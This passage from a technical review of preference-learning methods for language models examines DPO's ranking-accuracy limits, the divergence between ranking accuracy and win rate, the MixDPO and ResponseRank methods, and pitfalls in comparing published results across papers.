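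Training cannot realistically correct the order of some pairs. In one HH-RLHF conversation about VPN services, the preferred response is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For Pythia, $c$ was 457.6. At $\beta$ = 0.1, ranking the preferred response higher would require a loss of about $10^{-20}$. The trained models' average loss on the pair was 3.05, so training had moved them further towards the rejected reply.

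IPO, a variant of DPO, trains every margin towards a fixed target. If the reference policy favours the wrong response by more than that target, even a policy with zero loss ranks the pair wrongly.

### How accurate could a perfectly trained policy be?

If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the winner and training is perfect, the Bradley-Terry model implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

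In the running example, judges prefer a to b by 2 to 1. If the reference policy favours b by 3 to 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy still favours b by 1.5 to 1, even though its scores match the judges exactly. At $\beta$ = 0.1 it favours a by 341 to 1.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues used this formula to calculate an *idealised ranking accuracy* for the four preference-trained models at five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The median was between 97 and 99 per cent for three models and lower for Gemma. The gap between the median and the measured accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

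That gap is probably too large. When all four judges agreed, the calculation used odds of 999 to 1, but four judges will often agree even when the preference is much weaker. In the running example, a beats d only four times in five, yet all four judges would choose a over d 41 per cent of the time.

The whole-response figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For Zephyr, the lowest idealised accuracy was 90 per cent. At $\beta$ = 10, preference odds as high as 999 to 1 can reverse the reference policy's ranking only if it favours the loser by less than 2 to 1. Zephyr's supervised version ranked 41.5 per cent of pairs correctly, so to reach 90 per cent, it would have to favour the loser by less than 2 to 1 in more than four fifths of the pairs it got wrong. The per-token figures are more plausible, because average probabilities per token differ much less between responses.

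The tested models date from 2019 to 2024, and newer models may differ in accuracy, but the algebra applies to any reference policy. Wu and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that newer models also reproduce an order imperfectly, although the experiments compared rankings by score. Even when trained on clean rankings, Qwen3-8B put only about 66 per cent of pairs in the right order with DPO and 68 per cent with Plackett-Luce, calculated from the reported Kendall's τ. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* adds that learning speed depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect different responses.

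### When ranking accuracy and win rate part

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the policy's own responses to another model's. Ranking accuracy is measured on responses already in the dataset, which the policy may almost never write. Suppose a policy gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. It reproduces the running example's order and odds exactly, but 91 per cent of the time it writes something else, which could be better than a or worse than d.

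The reverse can also happen. A policy may nearly always answer the VPN question with useful advice, yet give any particular paragraph of advice a lower probability than "You're welcome", because the advice can be worded in very many ways and each has only a tiny share of the total probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does, but do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

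The researchers compared ranking accuracy with win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses. Both rose early in training. Once the model's parameters had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate. When the researchers gave the reference policy more weight in the loss, the two measures moved together.

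Later work on training data also suggests that a high win rate requires more than the right order. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones. Making the two responses more different helps largely because it tends to improve the preferred one.

### MixDPO: supervised training for close pairs

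*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MixDPO, a way to use pairs that developers often discard. MixDPO sorts pairs by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. It trains with DPO on the clear pairs first, then uses supervised training on the response labelled as the winner in pairs whose gap is below a threshold. This raises the winner's probability without pushing down the probability of the other response, which may be just as good.

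Llama-3-8B was first trained with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Pairs with larger gaps gave better results and faster learning. The main experiment used about 61,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. The results are for AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | Pairs given supervised training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | none | 9.37% | 16.77% |
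| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | about 18,700 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | about 30,700 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest gap between ratings, so the pairs below it appear to be exact ties. These pairs make up 12.1 per cent of the data, the same share of ties that Guo and colleagues found in the binarized version of UltraFeedback. If they are ties, the best version of MixDPO uses supervised training only on ties. Raising the threshold adds pairs with small but real preferences to the supervised stage, and the results get much worse. The experiment therefore supports treating ties differently more strongly than it supports supervised training on small-margin pairs in general.

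A test of noisy ratings supports this reading. The researchers moved the hardest tenth of the pairs into the DPO stage and used the next hardest tenth for supervised training instead. The length-adjusted win rate fell to 8.72 per cent, slightly below that of plain DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues similarly found that tied pairs made plain DPO worse.

The paper claims consistent improvement over DPO, but with Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6 per cent and DPO scored 20.4. MixDPO did slightly better than DPO on the third benchmark, MT-Bench. Using the supervised stage instead of discarding the close pairs mainly raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so the stage may help partly by making responses shorter.

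### ResponseRank: learning from the strength of a preference

A list of winners doesn't tell a reward model how strong each preference was. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, estimate this from other information, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly they answered. An annotator who reads slowly may take a long time over every comparison, so the method uses only the relative strength of preferences within a group:

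1. Divide the comparisons into groups where the signal should have the same meaning, such as those by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an artificial item with a fixed value of zero at the bottom.
4. Fit the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking, with each comparison's margin in place of a response's score.

The artificial item encourages each winner to score higher than its loser. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

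Suppose that in the running example all four annotators prefer a to d, but only three prefer a to b. ResponseRank then ranks the comparison of a with d first, the comparison of a with b second, and the artificial item last. The exponentials of their margins are 4, 2 and 1, so this ranking has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381. Bradley-Terry would widen the margin from a to d with a force of 0.200 and the margin from a to b with a force of 0.333. ResponseRank uses forces of 0.429 and 0.048, so it widens the margin for the strong preference much more than for the weak one. If a is far above d and only a little above b, then b must be above d, even if nobody has compared them.

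ResponseRank discards tied preferences, though Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that later versions could use them as evidence of small differences. When two comparisons are equally strong, as a over b and b over d are here, the method can put them in separate rankings so that neither is ranked above the other.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The researchers also trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per comparison, and repeated each experiment 30 times. With annotator agreement as the signal, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with Bradley-Terry. With the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, the gain was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time worked poorly as a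 signal, perhaps because annotators also spent time writing justifications and answering other questions.

Random strength rankings also beat the main Bradley-Terry baseline on MultiPref's own test data, though not on RewardBench 2. Some of the benefit on MultiPref therefore comes from the shape of the loss, which seems to reduce overfitting. The reported baselines do not show whether a simpler method could use agreement just as well. For example, a developer could keep Bradley-Terry and use the share of votes as the label, as in the half-win treatment of ties.

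Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language-model policy with these reward models. In small experiments on simulated control tasks, policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

Other methods collect or use preference strength more directly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements of which of two preferences is stronger and reports the most benefit on small datasets. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts graded labels into margins that are equally spaced by default. This assumes more than ResponseRank, which uses only the order. Liu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain edges in GraphDPO a weight between 0 and 1, but have not tested this.

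### Why published comparisons are hard to read

The main experiments differ in who or what supplied the order, and in how the researchers measured success.

| Source of the order | Experiment | Kind of order | Main outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Chen, Malladi and colleagues, DPO | pairs | ranking accuracy, win rate |
| People | Kaufmann and colleagues, ResponseRank | pairs ranked by strength | reward model accuracy |
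| People | Guo and colleagues, TODO on arena votes | pairs with ties | accuracy on clear pairs, MT-Bench |
| GPT-4 ratings | Pang and colleagues, MixDPO | pairs with rating gaps | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |
| Automatic metric | DPO-RK and DPO-D in translation | pairs with ties | translation quality at a given KL divergence |
| Reward model | PRO on longer lists | strict lists | another reward model's grade |
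| Reward model | LiPO-λ | lists with quality labels | win rate |
| Reward model | Zhao and colleagues, Ordinal Preference Optimization (the earlier version of PPA) | lists with quality labels | win rate |
| Reward model | Tang and Feng, ranked choice | best response or top-*k* list | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Verifier | Liu and colleagues, GraphDPO | ranked classes | correct answers, tests passed |
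| Verifier | POLPO | partial order | fully correct programs |

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even for the same method and benchmark. Gupta and colleagues reported a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 16.9 per cent for a Llama-3-8B base model after DPO on UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues reported 9.37 per cent for a similar model under a different judge. That difference is larger than most gaps between objectives within either paper. Training data also affects scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that, with the DPO procedure held fixed, a small, carefully selected mixture of preference data outperforms larger datasets.

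Listwise methods often train on more responses per prompt than the DPO baseline does. A fairer baseline is DPO on all pairs from the same list, which came much closer to the listwise methods in Zhao and colleagues' Mistral experiment. A DPO baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be if it always uses the worst response as the rejected one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) instead recommends a rejected response whose reward is two standard deviations below the prompt's average, and pairs chosen this way gave steadily better results as the number of samples grew.

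Some experiments use a fixed dataset, while others use fresh responses from the policy being trained. Fresh responses show the model's current mistakes, so a method that uses them may beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset for that reason alone. MPO's lead over DPO, for example, was larger when the model generated its own responses, but the DPO figure in that comparison came from another paper.

Each objective may also need a different $\beta$. In the running example, DPO-RK corrects the pair a and b almost twice as strongly as DPO, so the same $\beta$ can move the two policies by different amounts. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore tried several values and compared policies at the same KL divergence. Pang and colleagues instead compared most of their results with models that another team had already trained, and tested MixDPO's threshold on the benchmark they used for their headline result.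 One of their baselines, SelectiveDPO, had a win rate of 30.43 per cent with the Llama base model but 1.12 per cent with the instruction-tuned version. Such a large drop may reflect poor settings more than a weak objective.

The judge may also share the biases of the model that labelled the training data. One of Zhao and colleagues' judges was ArmoRM, which had also labelled their lists, and they added other judges to reduce this effect. GPT-4 rated the pairs used to train MixDPO, and a later model from the same company judged the results. A policy could then win by learning that model family's biases, including any bias toward longer answers.

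Small differences may also be due to chance. By Lee's rule of thumb, comparing two policies directly on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, with one judgement per prompt, would reliably detect a difference only if one policy won at least 55.7 per cent of the time. Detecting a 51 per cent win rate would take about 26,000 judgements.
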